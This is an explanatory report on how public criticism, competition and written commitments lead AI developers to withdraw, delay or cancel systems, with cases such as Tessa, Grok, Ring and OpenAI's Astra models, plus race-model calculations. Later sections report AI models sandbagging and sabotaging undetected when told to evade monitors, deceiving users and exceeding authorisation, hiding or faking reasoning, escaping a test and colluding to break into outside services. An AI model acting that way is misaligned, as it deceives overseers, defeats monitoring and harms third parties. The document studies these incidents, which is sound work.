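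*Dissemination* was just as quick, because the activist's Instagram post went viral. The *dialogue* between NEDA and its critics began with a NEDA vice-president accusing the activist of lying and asking her for more proof. The vice-president deleted the comment and retracted it when other users objected. Two days after the post, NEDA announced its *decision* to shut Tessa down.

*Death*, the last phase, covers what happens after an owner gives up a system. Most owners did not revisit decisions their systems had already made, so job applicants rejected by an algorithm stayed rejected. None of the 40 compensated anyone for psychological harm. Closing Tessa therefore protected future users without helping people who had already followed its advice. A product can also continue after a customer stops using it. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company behind it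 renamed itself Geolitica. Another police supplier later bought some of its technology and still maintains versions of it.

Criticism got Tessa withdrawn quickly, but the conditions were unusually favorable. NEDA exists to help the people the chatbot endangered, and the firings had already put the organization in the news. A company that earned money from Tessa would have had more reason to keep it running.

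### How owners put critics off

NEDA's denial and retraction follow a common pattern. Owners of other AI systems countered critics with their own evidence, or took months or even years to respond. Some withheld information that critics needed. Jordan's government, for example, refuses to say which signs of poverty its welfare algorithm, Takaful, uses.

A company can also contain a complaint in a friendlier way, by settling it in private. Zoom's feature for replacing the background in video calls worked worse for people with darker skin. The company responded only after one user's tweet about the problem went viral, and then invited him to a call. The call convinced him that Zoom took the problem seriously, but the public never learned what the company had promised. In the 40 cases, complaints that owners handled privately were less likely to end in a solution or a withdrawal.

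Many owners tried to repair a system before withdrawing it. A repair can be a way to delay withdrawal, though it may also remove the fault. It cannot satisfy critics who object to the system's purpose, since more accurate facial recognition, for example, is also more effective surveillance.

Courts or government enforcement can still force an unwilling owner to abandon a system, but in past cases this took much longer than a voluntary decision, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm set care budgets for disabled people, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before the state settled. An owner who expects critics to give up before a case is resolved has little reason to respond to them.

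### Seven factors that help or hinder a campaign

Johnson and colleagues compared systems that fell within days with others that lasted for years, and identified seven differences.

| Factor | What makes abandonment more likely or faster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people harmed use the product themselves | Users of Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee-Luda complained of hate speech, and the company disabled it 20 days after launch |
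| Stated purpose | Critics can see what the owner wants from the system and attack that aim | Campaigners challenged the claim that surveillance makes people feel safe |
| Dependencies | Little else relies on the system | Arkansas, by contrast, needed a new way to allocate home care when a court struck down its algorithm |
| Public notice | The owner announces the system before using it | Missouri published its home-care algorithm for comment, and researchers found that it would cut many people's care |
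| Access | Outsiders can test the system | Researchers measured the error rates of commercial facial recognition by race and gender |
| Visibility | The press or a viral post spreads the criticism | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool soon after an Associated Press story |
| Oversight | Lawmakers are willing to ban a use outright | Somerville, Massachusetts, banned its city employees from using facial recognition |

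The difference between a system's users and its subjects, the people it is used to judge, matters most for market pressure. Companies withdrew consumer products faster than systems that organisations used to judge other people, who often did not know that the system existed. Subjects are also usually not party to the system's sale, like a tenant whose landlord sets the rent with an algorithm.

How much each factor contributes is harder to determine, because a consumer chatbot typically has several at once. Its users can test it, share what it wrote and live without it. Johnson and colleagues interpreted timelines and did not try to separate these effects statistically. They also relied on public documents, and suspect that some owners had unpublished reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial prospects.

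### Responses to AI incidents in the press

Most AI incidents never lead to a campaign. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) look more broadly at the responses to incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three databases of media-reported incidents and used one news article for each, usually the first the database linked. A language model listed the responses each article mentioned, then sorted them into 32 types. This left 6,893 classified entries.

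| Response that the article reports | Share of classified entries, lowest to highest of the three databases |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or enforcement action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system, or limits on its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other financial measures or market restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Because one entry can appear in several rows, restriction or withdrawal features in about a fifth to a quarter of the entries. Some of these measures were not voluntary, such as OpenAI's decision to block ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, which followed an order from the Italian data protection authority. Others were minor, such as reminders in ChatGPT to take a break. However, the model did not apply the label for restriction or withdrawal when the owner of the technology site CNET paused AI-written articles after readers found errors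 and copied phrases in them.

Market restrictions include removing a product from an app store, excluding a company from a buyer's list of suppliers, and refusing to sell, as when several companies limited police use of facial recognition in 2020. Popchanovska and colleagues group these restrictions with settlements and damages, so market restrictions alone account for at most the 12.6–15.8% in the table, and probably much less.

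Legal action appears more often than restriction in these articles, but this does not prove that courts and regulators achieve more than critics. Lawsuits are public and make good news stories, while a company may retrain a model without telling anyone. Denial is probably more common than the table shows, because a company that stays silent rarely gives a journalist anything to report. The model and one of the human checkers also often disagreed about which entries contained a denial.

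Because each entry relies on a single article, it would normally miss a withdrawal that came three weeks after the first report. The model recorded no response for 2,803 entries (29%), either because the article mentioned none or because it did not describe an AI incident. Articles also describe promises and completed actions in much the same language, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies kept their promises or whether any response reduced harm.

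### Ring's planned partnership with Flock

Three cases from early 2026 show what companies give up under criticism. In October 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, announced a partnership with Flock Safety, which supplies police departments with cameras that read number plates. The partnership would have let police use Flock's software to ask nearby Ring owners for video, and the owners could have refused.

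The criticism peaked after Ring advertised a different product, Search Party, during the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026. Search Party uses AI to look for lost dogs in footage from cameras around a neighbourhood, and many viewers concluded that the same technology could look for people. Privacy groups and Senator Ed Markey criticised Ring's owner, Amazon, and some customers announced they were getting rid of their cameras. Four days after the advertisement, Ring and Flock cancelled their partnership.

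Ring said the project would have needed far more time and resources than expected. That may be true, but the timing suggests the outcry at least hastened the decision. Ring gave up little, because the link to Flock had never launched and customers lost nothing they already had. It kept Search Party, the product in the advertisement, and an optional feature that recognises the faces of regular visitors. Police could also still request footage through Ring's partnership with another supplier, Axon.

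Much of the potential harm would have fallen on people who weren't customers, since a doorbell camera also films passers-by. Customers could easily side with them because they walk past their neighbours' cameras too.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. OpenAI planned the feature for December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and in late March shelved it indefinitely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the objections came from staff, investors and advisors, all of whom the company had reason to listen to.

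OpenAI's wellbeing advisers were the first to object to its planned erotic mode. They unanimously opposed it when the company briefed them in January, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get around the age checks, and one adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The plan carried legal as well as moral risk, because OpenAI already faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The company still took another two months to shelve it.

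Some employees asked how an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's stated mission to benefit humanity. Staff can object before the public knows what a company is building, and a company that ignores them may lose people who are hard to replace. But their influence is limited because those who work to prevent harm often lack training and support from their organisation. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found this in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, even though awareness of possible harms had grown and work to prevent them had become more routine. Most of the studies relied on interviews, which are better for identifying obstacles than for measuring how often an objection stops a product.

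In January, before the decision, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, who had opposed adult mode. TechSpot cites reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to concerns she had raised. The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI punished dissent.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that their objection may have been decisive. The feature was also hard to build. Models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI's system for estimating a user's age was wrong about 10% of the time. If it was wrong equally often about minors, it would have let in about one in ten of those who tried to use the feature.

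OpenAI was also cutting back for other reasons. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, linked the decision to a new focus on core products. OpenAI closed its video generator Sora in the same week, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026) adds that it had also scaled back or dropped a shopping feature as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. OpenAI might have shelved adult mode as part of these cuts even if nobody had objected. The Next Web nevertheless sees the decision as a sign that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent are starting to correct the company's course. The sequence of events supports a more limited conclusion, that OpenAI gave way once the feature also looked like a low-profit distraction. The advisers' unanimous opposition had not stopped the project in January.

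OpenAI shelved the erotic chatbot before launching it, but did not rule out launching it later. The company said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still considering the idea, with no date set, and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content.

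### Grok's edited images of real people

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was already on the market when critics mobilised against it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied, producing sexual images of real people, including children. The images drew "global condemnation", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*. The victims had not consented, and many had never used Grok. Grok's own account posted the images on X, where anyone could see them.

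X first responded on January 9 by limiting image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. This meant fewer people could misuse the tool, but it also made access to the tool a reason to subscribe. On January 14, X announced that it would stop the account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It kept Grok's other image functions. Journalists who tested the chatbot over the following weeks could still obtain sexualised images of real people, in part through Grok's separate app.

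Victims, campaigners, journalists and governments had all pressed for these limits. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok between X's two announcements. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on the day of the second announcement. X therefore risked fines and further bans as well as the loss of users and advertisers. The limits of January 14 are best classed as anticipatory, and there is no reliable way to divide the credit between the critics and the regulators. Public outrage also gave the regulators a reason to act quickly.

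### Features that a company can spare

In all three cases, critics could name the company responsible and describe the harm in terms anyone would understand. The cases differed in how much the company would give up by withdrawing. Ring and OpenAI dropped projects that had not yet earned anything, while X had a working product and restricted one use of it in steps. In the simplified condition for holding back, *q* × *L* × *V* > *g*, an unlaunched side project has a small *g*, so even a modest threat to the company's reputation can outweigh it. Meta's Galactica, a language model for scientific text and one of Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases, also fits this pattern. Meta took down the public demonstration within three days of releasing it but kept the model available to researchers.

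Public criticism did not lead Jordan to withdraw its welfare algorithm, Takaful, so this case tests the pattern drawn from successful campaigns. Jordan launched Takaful in May 2019 with World Bank funding and keeps its criteria secret. The algorithm ranks poor households to decide which receive cash. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023, which several large news outlets covered. The algorithm's owner was known, and it was causing serious harm by wrongly turning away people in need. After complaints, the government stopped using it to set the amount of each payment but still used it to decide who qualified. Takaful was still running when Johnson and colleagues completed their study.

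Publicity and a named owner were therefore not enough to get Takaful withdrawn. The third condition was missing because Jordan could not switch the system off without another way to choose who receives the money. The people it harmed also could not leave it. But a government does not lose customers when it ignores criticism, so this case may be better evidence about states than about companies.

In 2017 Epic, which sells software for patient records, launched a model that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Several hundred US hospitals used it. From 2021 outside researchers and journalists showed that it was less accurate than Epic had reported and raised many false alarms. Epic rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different definition of what to predict, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data,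 but did not withdraw it. The evidence was strong and the company was well known, but its customers were hospitals, not the patients at risk, and the hospitals had built the warnings into their daily work.

If the new version works better, patients may have gained more from the repair than from a withdrawal. But the case supports the view that critics can most easily get a product withdrawn when few people depend on it. If so, there is little reason to expect that they could make a developer withdraw its main model, which brings in most of its revenue and which other companies have built products on.

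## How competition affects decisions to delay or cancel a release

A developer's main model competes directly with its rivals' main models, so a delay can drive customers to those rivals. Even so, OpenAI slowed work on its strongest model in August 2026 and cancelled the next version in September, and Google withheld its new flagship model from the public for about two weeks. Competition can hurt or help a careful company, depending mainly on how much the company gains by being first and how much an accident would harm it.

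Competition discourages companies from delaying a release to do more testing, because a company loses more by waiting when a rival is close to launching. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the company that launches first may win customers who find it hard to switch later, and that it gets first pick of scarce data, hardware and researchers. A rival that falls behind can cut its testing to catch up, which gives the leader a reason to cut more.

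### A race in which every team cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how far several teams would cut safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. In their model, each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

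A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability, so a team can easily win by skipping precautions.

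Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But if it wins, it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. With *n* evenly matched teams it wins one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, at

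*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they return to complete safety.

When teams cut safety precautions, the most capable team still wins, as it would have if every team had been equally careful. The only lasting effect of the race is a more dangerous AI.

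Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. They compared cases where no team knows any team's capability, even its own, where each team knows only its own, and where every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
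|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, but has to choose its precautions for an average case if it doesn't know its own strength. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second-best team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

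There are exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that takes risks is then unlikely to win.

AI companies publish test scores for their systems, so their situation is closer to the model's case of full information than to its case of ignorance. The model fits them less well in other ways. It assumes one finish line and one winner, while companies release new systems every few weeks and the company in second place still has plenty of customers. It also leaves out customers and courts, which could punish a careless team before a disaster. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous than for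 estimating how dangerous the present one is.

### Two companies that could wait

An example with invented numbers shows when competition makes companies more cautious rather than less. Companies A and B have each built a model that needs more testing. Each can wait or release early, and a company that releases early faces an expected accident cost *c* from lawsuits, repairs and lost customers.

| | B waits | B releases early |
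|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 90 − *c* |
| **A releases early** | A gets 90 − *c*, B gets 10 | A gets 50 − *c*, B gets 50 − *c* |

With *c* = 10, A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 80 by releasing and 50 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 40 by releasing and 10 by waiting. B is in the same position, so both release and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if both had waited.

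A company that releases early always gains 40 at its rival's expense, so once *c* exceeds 40, each company does better by waiting, again whatever the other does. Drug companies also compete to be first, but Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and the market keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making unsafe products expensive enough.

Harm to outsiders doesn't affect either company's choice, because *c* doesn't include it. Both companies would still release at *c* = 10 even if every early release also caused 1,000 in damage to people who deal with neither company.

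Companies also have more reason to wait if being first is worth less. Suppose customers hardly care who launches first, so that a lone early release brings in 55 instead of 90, and the company that waits gets 45 instead of 10. An accident cost of 10 is then enough to make both wait. This may often be realistic, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and has a clearer idea of what buyers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and they say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic cases.

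### When rivals can cooperate on safety

Companies that would all prefer to wait but separately choose to release face what economists call a *collective action problem*. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, expecting others to do the same. Companies that cooperate in this way can still compete on everything else. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely.

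| Factor | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | A is more confident that B will wait |
| Shared upside | Both get more than 50 if they both wait |
| Low exposure | A company that waits alone gets more than 10 |
| Low advantage | A company that releases alone gets less than 90 − *c* |
| Shared downside | Both get less than 50 − *c* if they both release |

Customers who pay extra for safe products increase what two competing companies gain if both hold back an unsafe release, and reduce what one company loses if it holds back alone. Liability for accidents reduces what a company gains by releasing alone and makes the outcome worse for both if both release.

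Trust makes no difference with the original numbers, because each company's best choice is the same whatever it expects the other to do. Trust matters if a lone early release brings in only 55 − *c* while the company that waits still gets 10, perhaps because its investors lose patience. With *c* = 10, waiting is then better if the other company waits (50 against 45) but much worse if the other releases (10 against 40). Waiting is the better choice only if a company thinks the other is more than about 86% likely to wait. Two companies that both want to wait could therefore both release because each fears the other will.

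Askell and colleagues recommend openness as a remedy, since a company that shows what it is doing about safety gives its rivals a reason to trust it. This need not conflict with the race model, in which the dangerous knowledge is about capability rather than precautions. A company could in principle publish its safety tests without disclosing how far ahead it is. In practice this is difficult, because a warning that a model is dangerous also reveals how capable it is. Secrecy about capability can also hinder trust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

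Companies are more likely to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, because one that stops cooperating can expect its rivals to retaliate later. An outside body that can impose penalties also helps. The US nuclear industry's self-policing organisation, the best-known success of voluntary cooperation, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because it works with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

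### How seriously experts take the pressure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could change their ratings after reading one another's reasons. Competition that leads companies or states to rush out unsafe systems tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

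The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical countermeasures, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, but competition fell to 10% or below, so the experts considered it a serious risk that could be reduced. These figures are averages of opinion, and a loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The figures also cover races between states, which no company can end by itself.

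*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines how competition weakens caution inside companies, using company documents and reports of governance disputes to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four have teams or procedures for responsible AI. Frimpong argues that under pressure to launch, these formally remain in place but lose influence over decisions, because reviewers have less time, can only advise, or share responsibility with so many other departments that nobody has to listen to them. However, all four companies compete hard, so the study cannot isolate the effect of competition. OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 provide a different kind of test, because the company did hold back.

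### The pause on Astra

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Work that met those rules continued.

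In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI added that after the Hugging Face break-in it had paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company cited Astra's abilities, the break-in and the speed of its own research as reasons. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

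OpenAI accepted the delay mainly to protect third parties, whom an attacker using Astra or the model itself might have targeted, although a serious attack carried out with Astra would also have damaged the company. The pause was more than quality control, because customers have no reason to complain that a model is too good at finding security flaws, and companies that defend networks would pay for that ability.

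OpenAI's pause may also have been publicity. A company that calls its next model dangerously capable is advertising it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quoted Altman's statement that "caution is warranted" but said nobody doubted the model would soon be out. Publicity is unlikely to have been the only motive, since OpenAI reported delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

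The released model was safer in some respects. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much the pause contributed, because some of the safety improvements came from earlier stages of training. Astra was also harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. According to Axios, OpenAI called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious, but the company still released Astra.

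OpenAI's rivals did not become equally cautious when it slowed down. Anthropic, which had softened its own pause commitment in February, said on August 14 that a pause would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, within hours of OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the critical level, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Google and Meta also announced updates to their leading models that week. The companies had presumably planned these launches earlier, so the timing does not prove that they sped up because OpenAI had slowed down.

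Observers disagreed about the value of the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it and argued for "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard rather than a delay of fixed length. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought that OpenAI was making a genuine effort and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, competition for staff was pushing OpenAI towards caution, despite the opposite pressure from competition for customers.

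Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and called on governments to intervene (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly agreed, telling reporters that companies and countries needed ways to coordinate such slowdowns. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed joint limits on how capable models may become.

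### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on September 28 it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully.

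These faults would have hurt paying customers first. Gangwar reports that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but customers would struggle to leave a model to work alone if it exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it did. The decision was both voluntary restraint and ordinary quality control. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, took that view in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it "peculiar that we even debate this".

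The comparison with carmakers is fair, but a carmaker can usually tell whether a brake works. OpenAI had to decide how much deception in a test was too much, and it had no outside standard to use. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the company's willingness to stop a release after poor safety tests, but wanted independent oversight so that such decisions do not depend on the company alone. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it a small step and argued that regulation mattered more than slowing down, because "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

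A desire for publicity explains this cancellation less well than it explains the Astra pause. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after a newspaper reported it, and a model's reputation for deceiving users does not help sell it. The company could still present the decision as proof of its high standards.

The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with only one product. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI had added the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models the week before. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol in the same few days that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. In terms of the two-company example, OpenAI's exposure was low because its customers already had models that were nearly as good.

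OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. According to a summary by Davis (2026), the company had said it would investigate the faults, strengthen its monitoring and keep using the same underlying model for research. The cancellation therefore kept one faulty version from the public for good, but delayed OpenAI's series of flagship models by only a few weeks. Whether the delay made people safer depends on whether the company removed the cause of the deception or, as Barez warned can happen, merely trained the model to do better on the tests that had revealed it.

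### Google's two-week limit on Gemini 4 Argon

Two days after OpenAI's cancellation, Google announced its own flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, but withheld it from the public "for now" (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google first gave access to a small group of trusted testers working on defence against cyberattacks. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get access next, with no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough.

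That took 13 days. On October 13, Google made Argon available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and added it to its Gemini app and search engine (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*).

The stated purpose was to protect outsiders. Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program gives governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic had set the precedent in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Thirteen days is enough to find some flaws, but large organisations often need longer to repair them, so the head start was probably modest.

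Commercial motives would have produced much the same schedule. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the general release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. By announcing Argon on September 30, Google could publish its impressive test scores in the same week as its rivals' launches, before the product was ready for everyone. Companies also commonly test software with selected users for a short time before a general release. This decision is the weakest evidence of restraint of the three, because Google gave up less than two weeks of general sales and may have planned that delay anyway.

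Even so, by the autumn the three leading American developers had each released a powerful model to selected users first. Competition may have helped spread the practice. A company risks less by limiting early access when its rivals do the same, which is the low exposure that Askell and colleagues describe. It may also look reckless if it is the only one that doesn't limit access.

### What a company does with a model it has not released

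These decisions governed who outside the company could use a model. They did much less to limit internal use, where the most serious accident of the summer happened. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test. They also got into four other services, which OpenAI has not named, according to Forlini. The models had been working together for months without the company's knowledge. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that closely watching records of such activity was "101 of agent monitoring".

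Release might even have been safer in this respect than internal testing. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was monitoring only the internal work it considered riskiest. In a later re-creation of the test with those safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted systems it was supposed to leave alone in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did.

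Other developers have had similar problems. Axios reported that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create false online identities.

The Astra pause is unusual because it covered internal work. Under its new rules, OpenAI monitors all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI also now requires Astra and similar models to pass a behaviour check before its own staff use them. These measures address the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face far more directly than a later launch date would. But customers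 cannot see whether OpenAI follows them, and a rival that skips them saves the computing power they require.

On November 24 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most advanced internal models, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or invented a false version of it for the people checking them. Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future models to the public, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company.

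Stopping the release of such models would protect people from criminals who might misuse them, but not from a model that escapes a test. It would also weaken market pressure, since customers cannot punish faults in a product they have never used. The race might continue anyway, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales but can still use the model to write software and do research, including research on the next model. Its rivals would then have to guess how far ahead it was. In the race model, not knowing rivals' strength usually makes the race somewhat safer. But the race is safest when companies don't know their own strength either, and a company that uses its model every day knows its own strength well.

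## Written promises to hold back, and whether companies keep them

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it had to decide for itself how much deception was too much. A company can instead write down in advance what would make it hold back. Outsiders can then compare its actions with its promise, and a company that breaks the promise looks unreliable as well as careless.

In the simplified condition for holding back, *q* × *L* × *V* > *g*, a promise can raise both the chance that customers notice a reckless release (*q*) and the share of future profit the company then loses (*L*). The imaginary company with future profits of $1,000 million expected to lose $60 million by rushing and to gain $150 million, so it released its model. If a published promise raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.6 and *L* from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected loss would be $180 million and the company would wait. But a company can usually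 rewrite its own promise. If it does so openly, before it has had to give anything up to keep the promise, it may lose far less than by breaking it.

Promises also differ in what they require of rivals. A company can promise to stop whatever its rivals do. Outsiders can check this fairly easily, but a company that waits alone may lose most of its sales, as in the two-company example. A company can instead promise to stop if its rivals do. It then risks losing fewer customers, but it has to find out what its rivals are doing, and one rival that carries on may free all the others from their promises. Several companies can also agree on a joint limit. Nobody then has to wait alone, but the companies need a common measure and some penalty for exceeding the limit.

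### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments concerned precautions such as testing, security and public reporting, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. None of the commitments specified a test result that would oblige a company to delay or cancel a model.

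Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They used the wording of the commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

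OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year after the others, came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
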